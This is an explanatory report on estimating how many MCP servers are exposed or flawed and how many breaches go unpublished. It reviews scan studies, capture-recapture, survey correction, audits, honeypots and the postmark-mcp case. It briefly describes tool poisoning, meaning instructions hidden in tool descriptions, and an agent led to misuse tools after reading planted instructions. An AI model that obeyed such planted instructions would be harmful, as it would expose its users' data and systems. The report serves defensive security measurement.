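Source code is the only one of the three that lets outsiders look for flaws in local servers. But a researcher reading the code can't tell whether a server that accepts connections from any network is behind a firewall, which would make this harmless. Rapid7, a security company, tried to get closer to real use by discarding repositories that wouldn't run and reading the tool definitions of the rest. It found that running arbitrary code was the rarest capability, but its summary gives no counts.

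Researchers can also run the code in a laboratory and send it hostile input. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) describes a test of 273 open-source servers with a program called ToFu. ToFu checked, for example, whether a tool that was supposed to read only one folder could open a file outside it. The researchers verified 253 flaws in 118 of the servers, or 43%. This is good evidence about the code, but it doesn't show how many of the 118 servers anyone has deployed.

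### Padilla's four runs

Padilla scanned four times in July 2026.

| Run | Date | Candidates | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 2 | 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 3 | 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 4 | 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The 972 confirmed sightings were of 640 different servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with Corvus, a program he wrote for the purpose. The others rejected his probes, sent malformed replies or had gone offline.

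His 68 advisories, 19 of them public, are the strongest part of the study because he reviewed each flaw by hand. His counts by type of flaw are weaker. They total 275 findings, excluding weak authentication, and he doesn't report how many of those he checked and rejected. He also hasn't measured how often each Corvus test is right. He acknowledges that working alone makes confirmation bias possible.

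Padilla's figure for tool poisoning, meaning instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description or definition, shows why calibration matters. His tests flagged it in 47 of 414 servers (11%), while Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions and found none. Padilla's category is wider and includes tools that change during a session, and Kraishan could have missed disguised wording. Still, the gap is hard to explain unless at least one of the detectors works badly.

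Some of the manual confirmations also prove less than Padilla concludes. In one case, he asked a server to fetch an internal address where cloud machines can obtain their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address, and he infers that the credentials were accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a connection that eventually failed would cause much the same delay.

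Padilla counted tools rather than servers, and found 687 that offered to run system commands without a login. He rated only 17 to 41 servers as critical in each of the last three runs, and he describes the critical servers as those with such tools. A few dozen servers probably account for most of the 687 tools, so his result can be consistent with Rapid7's.

Of the 464 servers in run 3, 193 (41.6%) did not respond in run 4 three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as test versions that developers soon delete. That is plausible for many of them, but some may only have been offline when he scanned. The scanner may also have behaved differently between runs, since the number of confirmed servers more than tripled from run 2 to run 3 while the number of candidates rose by only 13%.

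The 41.6% loss rate should not be projected forward, because many of the 271 servers that survived from run 3 to run 4 are probably permanent services. Ten periods in a row at that rate would leave about two of the 464 servers after a month. Bharti shows how large the error from compounding can be. On a typical day, 1.47% of registry entries changed, which compounds to 36% over 30 days, but the measured share was 11.9% because the same entries kept changing.

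### No OAuth doesn't mean no login

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one application to act for her at another service without giving it her password. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key or token. In run 3, the only run for which Padilla gives the number, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without any credential. Padilla also refers to "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers", which overstates the problem about fourfold.

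The 91.8% is probably too high even for missing OAuth. Padilla excluded servers that answered his greeting with a demand for a login, so many of the better protected ones never entered the sample. Zhou and colleagues kept such servers and separated the cases:

| Login | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

By this count, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth and 41% lacked any login. The 41% is the best available figure for the share of open servers among those a public scan can find, but it is a poor measure of how much data was at risk. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and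 addresses. They don't say how many servers they looked at, so that one case can't be converted into a rate.

Servers that use OAuth can also be flawed. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one login flaw in each. In 114, a stranger could register an application with any return address. If a user then approved that application, the server would send the user's login code to the stranger.

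However, "every one" refers to only 119 servers, or 5% of the OAuth servers. The researchers chose only servers that let new applications register themselves, and that feature has the most common flaw. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls. The result is a serious warning about automatic registration, but it can't be generalized to all OAuth servers.

### Estimating the servers that nobody found

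Every scan misses some servers. Capture-recapture estimates the number missed, using the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

Padilla's run 3 "marked" 464 servers. Run 4 found 296, and 271 of them, or 91.6%, had the mark. If the 464 were also 91.6% of all servers, the total follows:

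$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{464 \times 296}{271} \approx 507$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two lists, and *m* is the number of servers on both.

The estimate of 507 can't be right for all public servers. Runs 3 and 4 together found 489 different servers, which would leave only 18 undiscovered. Some of the 640 servers Padilla saw over the four runs had disappeared before run 3, which could explain why that total is higher than 507. But Zhou and colleagues had already confirmed 7,973 addresses in a study published in May, and Padilla's search on Censys, another internet scanning service, returned about 21,000 results on 1 May. Even if most of the Censys results were duplicates or false matches, 507 would be far too low.

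The formula works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a server on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Padilla used the same eleven sources for both runs, so a server in those sources had a good chance of being found twice, while one outside them could not be found at all. Suppose the sources cover 500 of 1,000 servers. If each run finds 400 of those 500 at random, about 320 will be on both lists. The formula then gives 400 × 400 / 320 = 500, which is the number of servers in the sources rather than the total of 1,000.

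Padilla's scanner took up to 500 results from each Censys query and never had more than 4,110 candidates in a run, so it could not have checked most of the 21,000 in either run.

The estimate also assumes that all servers are equally easy to find. A calendar connector is much easier to find if its author advertises it on GitHub and its web address contains "mcp" than if it runs at an unnamed cloud address. Servers that are easy to find tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

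The method requires the population to stay the same between the two samples, but two-fifths of the servers on the first list had gone within three days. Turnover usually raises the estimate, because the overlap shrinks when old servers leave and new ones arrive. It therefore can't explain why 507 is so far below the thousands of live servers, but because of it, 507 doesn't describe the population on either 21 July or 24 July. Matching errors have a similar effect. Padilla identified servers by their web addresses, so a server that changed address would count as one departure and one arrival.

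Comparing another pair of runs is a useful check. Padilla doesn't give the overlap between runs 2 and 3, but his totals limit it:

1. Runs 3 and 4 contained 489 of the 640 servers, so the other 151 appeared only in runs 1 and 2.
2. Run 1 found 72 servers, so at least 79 of the 151 were in run 2.
3. Run 2 found 140 servers, so at most 61 of them were also in run 3.
4. The estimate from runs 2 and 3 is therefore at least 140 × 464 / 61, or about 1,065.

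The same method, scanner and three-day interval thus give 507 for one pair and more than twice that for the other. Neither number is a sound estimate of how many public MCP servers exist. Lists from unrelated sources, such as an internet scan and companies' inventories of their own servers, would work better.

### Correcting for false alarms

A program that scans thousands of repositories will flag some code that is fine, so researchers usually check a random sample of the flags by hand and reduce the total by the share that were wrong. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of the registry's servers, searched it for 31 suspicious patterns and checked 42 flagged findings for each of seven types of flaw.

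The commonest type was code that would open a server to strangers, for instance by switching off the login:

1. The scanner flagged 1,373 of 14,353 servers, or 9.57%.
2. Of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked, 30 were real, or 71.4%.
3. So about 1,373 × 0.714 = 981 servers really had the problem, or 6.8%.

The result is uncertain because it rests on only 42 checks, and Kraishan gives a range of 5.4% to 7.9%. The correction changes the figure much more for command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a system command. The scanner flagged 152 servers for it, but only seven of the 42 findings checked were real. Applying that rate lowers the estimate from 152 servers to about 25, and the share from 1.06% to 0.18%.

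This calculation removes false alarms but doesn't add the flaws that the scanner missed. Kraishan also checked 120 files that the scanner hadn't flagged and found a real problem in two, which the paper treats as a small miss rate. But the scanner left more than 240,000 files unflagged. If the 120 are typical, about 4,000 of those files contain a missed problem, compared with about 2,600 real problems among the scanner's 4,719 findings. Two cases are too few to support a firm estimate, but the missed flaws could easily outnumber the ones the scanner found.

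Trend Micro's study has the opposite problem because its agents raised many false alarms. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI agents to search about 19,000 MCP repositories on GitHub. An agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and another pass with the same model cut these to just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining reports to an agent running a different model, which kept 438. They then read those themselves and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

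Oliveira and Fiser then multiply 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to estimate that about 770 are vulnerable. But the 4.1% is a share of reported flaws. Applying it to the 15,000 reported flaws gives about 610 exploitable flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, and at that ratio the 610 would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3%. Oliveira and Fiser say the agent may have discarded up to 40% of the real flaws, though nobody checked this. If it discarded 40%, the share of vulnerable repositories would be about 3.9%, close to their figure of 4%.

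| Study | What it examined | Share with a problem | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live addresses | 41% | No login |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% | No OAuth |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registry entries | About 7.6% after correction | A serious flaw that the scanner's patterns can detect |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Code in about 19,000 repositories | About 2% to 4% | An exploitable flaw, not counting a missing login |
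| ToFu, as Divya describes it | 273 open-source servers in a laboratory | 43% | A tool that broke its own stated limits |

Kraishan's 7.6% and the 41% from Zhou and colleagues can both be right, because many registry entries are packages that people run on their own machines, where a login matters less, while Zhou and colleagues looked only at servers with a public address. The gap between Oliveira and Fiser's 2% and ToFu's 43% is larger, and both figures come from source code. ToFu ran each tool and counted every case where it broke its stated limits. Oliveira and Fiser excluded flaws that would give an attacker no new abilities, such as a way to change a database that the tool already lets its caller change. An operator choosing a server should probably worry more about the 43%, because a tool that breaks its limits can do harm once an agent has read planted instructions.

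### How OX Security reached 200,000

The largest estimate in circulation comes from the dispute over how the MCP kits start local programs. OX Security reported more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total". Its announcement doesn't show how it calculated the last figure. The only available account is in *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, which reports that OX found 7,000 servers on public addresses and extrapolated to 200,000 "from that ratio". It doesn't give the ratio. The two numbers imply nearly 29 vulnerable instances for each server OX found, but OX has published no evidence for that multiplier.

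The 7,000 figure is also a doubtful starting point. The article describes those servers as having the stdio transport active, but a scanner can't detect a stdio connection from outside. At most it can find applications that can start local programs, such as the 915 Langflow installations OX Security counted, which are not MCP servers. An application of this kind is vulnerable only if it lets users choose the command, and OX doesn't say how many of the 7,000 it checked for this.

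Several accounts that repeated the number dropped the "up to". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* describes 200,000 AI servers as at risk in its headline, but keeps the qualification in the text. The article that mentions the extrapolation ends by stating that OX "documented 200,000 servers". OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a later summary for managers, gives the figure as "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper limit into a minimum and replaces "vulnerable" with "exposed". The Hacker News (2026) was more careful and reported only the 7,000 servers and the downloads.

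The true number could be lower or higher than 200,000. No one can judge the estimate unless OX publishes its ratio and the sample behind it.

The 150 million downloads don't show how many servers are exposed or flawed. If the calendar connector's author runs automated tests 40 times a day, and each test downloads a fresh copy of the MCP kit, one small company accounts for 14,600 downloads a year. A large firm, however, may download the kit once and copy it to a thousand machines. A download count does show that a package is popular enough for a flaw in it to matter. If the download site counts each version separately, the counts can also show whether people are still downloading the faulty version a month after the fix. If they are, that is a good reason to repeat the warning.

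## Estimating breaches that nobody has published

A count of exposed servers or downloads can't be converted directly into a count of breaches. Intruders may never touch many of the exposed servers, and a malicious package can copy email through a local server that strangers can't reach. Five methods can help estimate the number of unpublished breaches: scaling up from known cases, comparing lists of incidents, surveying operators, auditing a random sample and running decoys. Little MCP data is available for any of them, so any estimate has to be a wide range.

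### Deciding what to count

An estimate must specify a kind of event, a period and a group of operators. One workable choice is breaches through MCP servers, beginning in 2026, at organisations with at least ten employees in the EU or the United States. This leaves out demonstrations, the Lisbon student's stolen key, and open servers that nobody is known to have entered. A breach that began in December 2026 and comes to light in 2028 still counts.

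The estimate also depends on what counts as one breach. If each combination of operator and cause counts as one, Mittwald's first breach counts once, but postmark-mcp would count once for every organisation whose email it copied.

### Scaling up from known cases

If *K* breaches are public and a share *r* of all breaches becomes public, the total *N* is about

$$N = \frac{K}{r}, \qquad r = p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{traced}} \times p_{\text{published}}$$

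The three shares simplify the longer chain of steps from a leak to a catalogue entry. Each applies only to the breaches that got through the step before. Suppose operators notice half of all breaches and trace 40% of those to the connector, and 30% of the traced cases reach a public list. Then *r* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, so each publicly listed breach represents about 17 breaches in total.

Those inputs are invented, and so are the others in this table:

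| Inputs | Noticed | Traced | Published | *r* | Breaches per known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 250 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 17 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.432 | 2.3 |

None of the rows is absurd, and no published measurements for MCP rule any of them out. Chance adds to the uncertainty. Even if 0.06 were exactly right, a single known case would be consistent with any total from 1 to about 90 at the 95% confidence level.

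The formula also treats all breaches alike. Suppose there are 10 large breaches, half of which become public, and 90 small ones, 1% of which do. About six breaches will be known, five of them large. An analyst who assumes that half of all breaches become public, as the large ones do, will estimate 12 breaches instead of 100. Because large breaches are more likely to become public, most of the 16 unknown breaches that the formula infers from Mittwald would be small, and an analyst who assumed they were all Mittwald's size would make the opposite mistake.

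Percentages borrowed from other research can also overlap. Sangari and colleagues estimate that 3% of cyber incidents reach public databases. That figure already accounts for incidents that are never published, so multiplying it by a separate publication rate would correct for them twice.

### Comparing lists of incidents

The capture-recapture formula from Padilla's scans also works on lists of incidents. Suppose 100 breaches happened and two researchers independently catalogued 20 each. About four would be in both catalogues, and 20 × 20 / 4 gives the correct total of 100. Now suppose the second researcher copied ten entries from the first catalogue and found the other ten independently, and one of those ten was also in the first catalogue. The overlap is 11, and the estimate drops to 36.

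Catalogues of MCP incidents copy one another, as Zealynx's did from AuthZed's timeline, so an estimate of unpublished breaches based on them would be too low.

Other errors push the estimate up. Breach letters to customers and records of malicious packages cover such different events that few cases could appear in both, and a small overlap produces a large estimate. The overlap also looks smaller than it is when nobody recognises that two entries describe one case. CYFIRMA didn't name the financial firm in its report, so an outsider couldn't match that case to a breach letter from the same firm.

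The most suitable lists are ones whose compilers don't see each other's work, such as incident responders' case files and regulators' confidential notices. A trusted body would have to match their entries. The method could not count breaches that nobody noticed, because those wouldn't be on any list. With one confirmed incident among the fifteen public cases, there is no overlap worth calculating yet.

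### Surveys and false alarms

Surveys can detect breaches that the victims noticed but did not disclose. But when real cases are rare, a few mistaken answers can outnumber them.

A hypothetical survey asks 1,000 firms whether they have had a breach through a connector. Ten of them, or 1%, have, and all ten say yes. Of the other 990, 5% wrongly say yes, perhaps because they remember a blocked attack or a breach that had another cause. About 50 of the 60 positive answers are therefore wrong, and the survey overstates the number of breached firms about sixfold.

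If the error rates are known, a formula can correct the result:

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Here π is the true share of victims, *p* is the share of respondents who said yes, *s* is the share of victims who say yes, and *f* is the share of non-victims who wrongly say yes. In the example, *p* is 5.95%, *s* is 100% and *f* is 5%, so π is 1%. With the same answers, π would be 2% if *f* were 4%, and below zero if *f* were 6%. A survey therefore can't estimate a rare event without measuring *f*, however many people it asks.

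### The 88% figure

The best-known survey figure about agents comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they use. In its survey, 88% of firms said they had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving AI agents in the previous year.

The market research firm Opinion Matters carried out the survey in December 2025. It questioned 750 technology executives (500 in the US and 250 in the UK) at banks and companies with at least 250 employees, according to the methodology note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*. Shadow AI Watch describes a separate group of 919 participants in the same research, and accounts differ on which group the 88% comes from.

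An executive who only suspected an incident could truthfully say yes. Some of the confirmed cases may also have been minor. nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* quotes a respondent whose agent was supposed to have read-only access but was making calls with greater permissions. That could count as an incident on the ladder of evidence, but nothing in the quotation suggests that data reached an outsider.

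The 88% figure reveals little about how many firms had a breach, as the correction formula shows. Suppose every firm that had a breach said yes. If 80% of the firms without one also said yes to such a broad question, then 40% of firms had a breach. If 85% did, the true share is 20%, and if 88% did, it is zero. These false-positive rates are invented. Estimating the real rate would require interviewing a sample of the executives who said yes and asking what happened.

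Other surveys have produced quite different numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, found that 65% of respondents reported agent-related incidents in the past year. The gap is wider for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Akamai found that 87% of respondents had experienced an API-related "security incident", while a report summarised in OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) found API-related "breaches" at 32% of organisations. The two surveys asked different people, but much of the difference is probably because "breach" is a narrower term than "security incident". The OECD's monitor also gave that report its own entry, although the report describes survey results rather than a specific event.

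Gravitee's 88% includes suspected incidents, but the headline of its healthcare release drops "suspected", and victorstack-ai's *1.5 Million Unprotected AI Agents* calls the figure an "88% incident rate". Gravitee asked about agents in general, not MCP, and a firm that said yes could have had one incident or many. Multiplying 88% by a number of companies would therefore not give a number of breaches.

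A better survey would ask each firm when one particular event began, what data left and through which server, and how the firm knows this.

### Auditing a random sample

Audits rely on logs and systems rather than an executive's memory. Investigators examine a random sample of operators from a complete list, then multiply the share that had a breach by the total number of operators. In another invented example, they find breaches at 3 of 300 operators sampled from a list of 20,000. The estimate is 1%, or 200 operators, with a 95% range of about 40 to 580.

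An audit that finds nothing is still informative. If the true share of breached firms is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen firms are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 300 firms are clean, the true share of breached firms is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 200 of the 20,000. If 30 firms were checked and all were clean, that would rule out only shares above about 10%.

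This bound assumes that the investigators would find every breach. If they would find only half because logs are missing, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Refusals can also distort the result, because a firm that suspects a breach may be more reluctant to let investigators in.

The biggest obstacle is the lack of a complete list of MCP operators to sample from. The 414 servers Padilla tested can't take its place, because they were the ones he could find that accepted his probes. He also looked for flaws, not signs of intrusion. An insurer or cloud provider could instead audit a random sample of its own customers, though the result would apply only to those customers.

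### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks real but has no legitimate users, so its owner can record attacks that a busy operator might miss. Results from MCP honeypots changed a great deal in less than a year.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, published results from several MCP decoys in November 2025. One was open, one required a key, and one had a key deliberately left where an attacker could find it. Visitors found all of them within days, but none attempted an MCP-specific attack. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) notes that GreyNoise hadn't tried a decoy whose code was on GitHub. It also calls it strange that GreyNoise hadn't seen security vendors scanning the whole internet.

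The quiet period had ended by early January 2026. GreyNoise's data for 3 to 9 January included a command injection campaign against MCP servers, according to OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026). Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on a decoy that imitated exposed AI systems. Techzine reported that by the end of January, 60% of that traffic came from people or programs looking for MCP servers.

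Scan counts do not measure breaches, because a scanner may only be looking for servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host with no MCP server and found attempts to open an MCP connection from 49 addresses. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, December 2026) reports 426,832 requests in four weeks to 14 decoys that imitated AI model servers rather than MCP servers. About three quarters of those requests only checked what the servers offered, such as which models were available.

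The most useful figures come from an open MCP decoy that researchers ran between May and July 2026. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises the results:

- about 1,000 sources reached the decoy,
- 596 of them spoke MCP,
- 24 exploited it.

There were 24 intruders, so a report of 1,000 attackers would overstate the number about fortyfold. The intruders ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, although a few busy intruders could account for much of the increase. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials against a live Amazon cloud account, presumably one the researchers had set up.

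If intruders arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that a similar server gets at least one in *t* days is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The decoy had 24 intruders in roughly 80 days, or 0.3 a day. By this formula, a similar real server that stayed open for three days would have a 59% chance of at least one intruder. If there were 40 such servers (an invented number), about 24 of them would have had an intruder.

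That calculation is based on one decoy, and the average rate does not show the increase from May to July. A new server is also safer until scanners find it, so three days may be too short for the formula to apply. Most importantly, the decoy needed no login and offered a shell and stored secrets, so it is a poor model for an ordinary calendar connector. Still, if real servers with the same dangerous tools stayed open for weeks, the figures make it likely that intruders entered some of them.

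Decoys can also show why operators miss attacks. In *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, the cloud security company Wiz describes attackers exploiting two MCP-related flaws in LiteLLM. In one attack, they installed a program that mines cryptocurrency and made the server's connection test appear to succeed. They then deleted the installation files, so an operator would have found little on the disk. Wiz doesn't give the number of attackers, so we can't calculate a rate from its results, but they are a reason to take low values for the "noticed" share seriously.

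A decoy on the internet can't detect a poisoned invitation, a malicious package or an accident like Asana's. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes a variant for users' own machines, in which the owner adds a false server to the AI agent's settings. Any contact with that server suggests that an intruder has been reading the settings. Placing such entries on a random sample of machines would combine a decoy with an audit.

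### Correcting for breaches that are not public yet

A count made in December 2026 will miss most breaches that began in November, because many victims are still investigating or haven't noticed. If people know how long publication usually takes, they can divide the known cases of each age by the share that is normally public by then. This example uses invented numbers:

| Time since the breach began | Known cases | Share normally public by then | Corrected number |
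|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 months | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 6 to 9 months | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| 3 to 6 months | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| Under 3 months | 2 | 20% | 10 |
| Total | 24 | | 40 |

The breach rate hasn't changed, even though the number of known cases falls from nine a quarter to two. The correction is least reliable for the latest quarter, where one more known case would add five to the total. The total of 40 also includes only breaches that will eventually become public. To include the rest, an analyst must also divide by the reporting fraction, defined as the share of breaches that are ever published.

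The delays in the known MCP cases were eight days for postmark-mcp, about eleven days for Mittwald and six weeks for Asana. OSV's catalogue record for postmark-mcp, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from the day after Koi's warning.

A more recent case may have taken much longer. In November 2026, the software security company Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers on GitHub that offered to check users' points on cryptocurrency exchanges. They installed a data-stealing program and a clipboard hijacker, which can replace a wallet address the user has copied with the attacker's. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) explains that the installation happened on Windows before the agent called any tool.

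The hijacker's 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). If the first payments came through the fake servers, more than eight months passed before the public warning. However, the same group had 36 live repositories, so some of the money may have come from people who never installed either server. The measured total can't be converted into a number of victims, since one trader could have lost most of it.

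Averaging these delays would underestimate the usual delay. A breach from October 2026 can be in a December list only if it became public within about two months, so breaches from that month that took longer to disclose are still missing. An analyst can reduce this error by using only older breaches, such as those from 2025, but that leaves very few cases for MCP.

### Where the 300 victims of postmark-mcp came from

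The most quoted estimate of victims of an MCP breach is for postmark-mcp. Koi, which called its estimate a "guestimate", started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which put the total at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

| Step | Value | Basis | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
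| Downloads | 1,500 a week | Measured | Includes automated downloads and harmless versions |
| Share in use | 20% | Assumed | No sample of users behind it |
| Organisations per copy in use | 1 | Assumed without comment | Ten developers at one firm count as ten organisations |
| Emails per organisation | 10 to 50 a day | Assumed | No sample of email traffic behind it |

The package's download count is the only measured number, and it is less informative than it looks. Koi wrote that people downloaded the package 1,500 times "every single week", but The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. The package was on npm for about ten days, so the weekly figure covers nearly the whole time it was available.

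Many of those downloads probably didn't involve a user. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the site counts every package file it delivers, including those sent to build servers, mirrors and robots that analyse new packages. Its counts are "definitely not the same as the number of 'users'".

New versions attract more automated downloads. *Download pumping*, by the security company Tenable, describes a test package whose downloads jumped when the company's researchers began publishing new versions. According to an engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, another package in the Tenable research had more than 700 versions and about 50,000 downloads in three days without any real users. That is about 70 automated downloads per version.

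By Snyk's timeline, postmark-mcp went from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 in three days, so it had at most 19 versions. If robots downloaded each one 70 times, they account for about 1,330 of the 1,643 downloads. Applying Koi's 20% to the remaining 310 or so gives about 60 organisations instead of 300. Even 60 may be too high, because the 310 would include people who downloaded only a harmless version. It may also be too low, because robots may have downloaded each version of this package fewer times than each version of the package with 700 versions. The true number of victims is probably well below 300, but the public evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

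The email estimate is weaker still, because it multiplies the doubtful figure of 300 by another guess. The package also did not copy messages sent from templates, so even an exact count of customers' emails would overstate the number copied.

Several publications made the estimate worse. Infosecurity Magazine referred to 15,000 users and BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* to 15,000 total downloads. Both kept the 20% and the 300 organisations, although 20% of 15,000 is 3,000. Techzine called the 20% an estimate but reported as fact that 3,000 to 15,000 emails flowed out every day. iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* described the email range as Koi's "conservative estimates", although Koi had used "conservative" only for the 20%.

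Postmark could have replaced most of this guesswork with a count, because every copied email passed through its service and had the same hidden recipient address. A search of its delivery records, before they expired, should have shown how many accounts had sent mail to that address and how many messages they had sent. Postmark's public statement includes neither number.

### Producing a range

The steps below use Mittwald as the one known case that fits the target defined at the start. All the shares are invented, so the result illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of MCP breaches.

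1. Write down the events, period, operators and unit. Here they are breaches that began in 2026, at organisations with at least ten employees in the EU or the US, with one breach per operator and cause.
2. Count the known cases that fit. Here *K* is 1.
3. Correct for delay. If 70% of the breaches that will ever become public are public by now, 1 becomes about 1.4.
4. Choose a low and a high value for each remaining share, and note which ones come from data. The low and high rows of the earlier table will do here.
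5. Combine them. Using all the low values together and then all the high ones gives about 3 to 360 breaches. It is unlikely that all three shares are at the same extreme, so a computer can instead draw each share at random between its limits, many times over. If it draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results run from about 9 to 130.
6. Widen the range for what the calculation left out. Firms with poor logs may be bad at noticing, tracing and reporting breaches, in which case the low values do tend to occur together. A single known case also leaves a lot to chance. A range from one to several hundred would be more realistic.
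7. Compare the result with an audit or decoy data for similar operators. If they disagree, check the definitions before averaging anything.
8. Publish the inputs with the range, and point out which one changes the result most. In this example it is the published share, which varies sixfold.

Large and small operators should have separate calculations whenever there is enough data, because their reporting rates differ so much.

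### Checking someone else's figure

A reader can test a published estimate with these questions:

- Does it count breaches, or does it include suspicions, flaws, open servers or downloads?
- Which period and which operators does it cover, and is one victim the same as one event?
- Which inputs did somebody measure, and which did the author assume?
- Is the first source available, and does it contain the same number, with any "up to" or "suspected" still attached?
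- Could robots, duplicates or catalogues that copy one another have produced much of the total?
- If the figure comes from a survey, how many of the positive answers did anyone check?
- If it comes from a sample, who had no chance of being in it?
- Does it allow for recent breaches that aren't public yet?
- How far does the result move if the least certain input is half or twice as large?
- Does the publisher sell a remedy, and has it released enough detail for a competitor to repeat the calculation?
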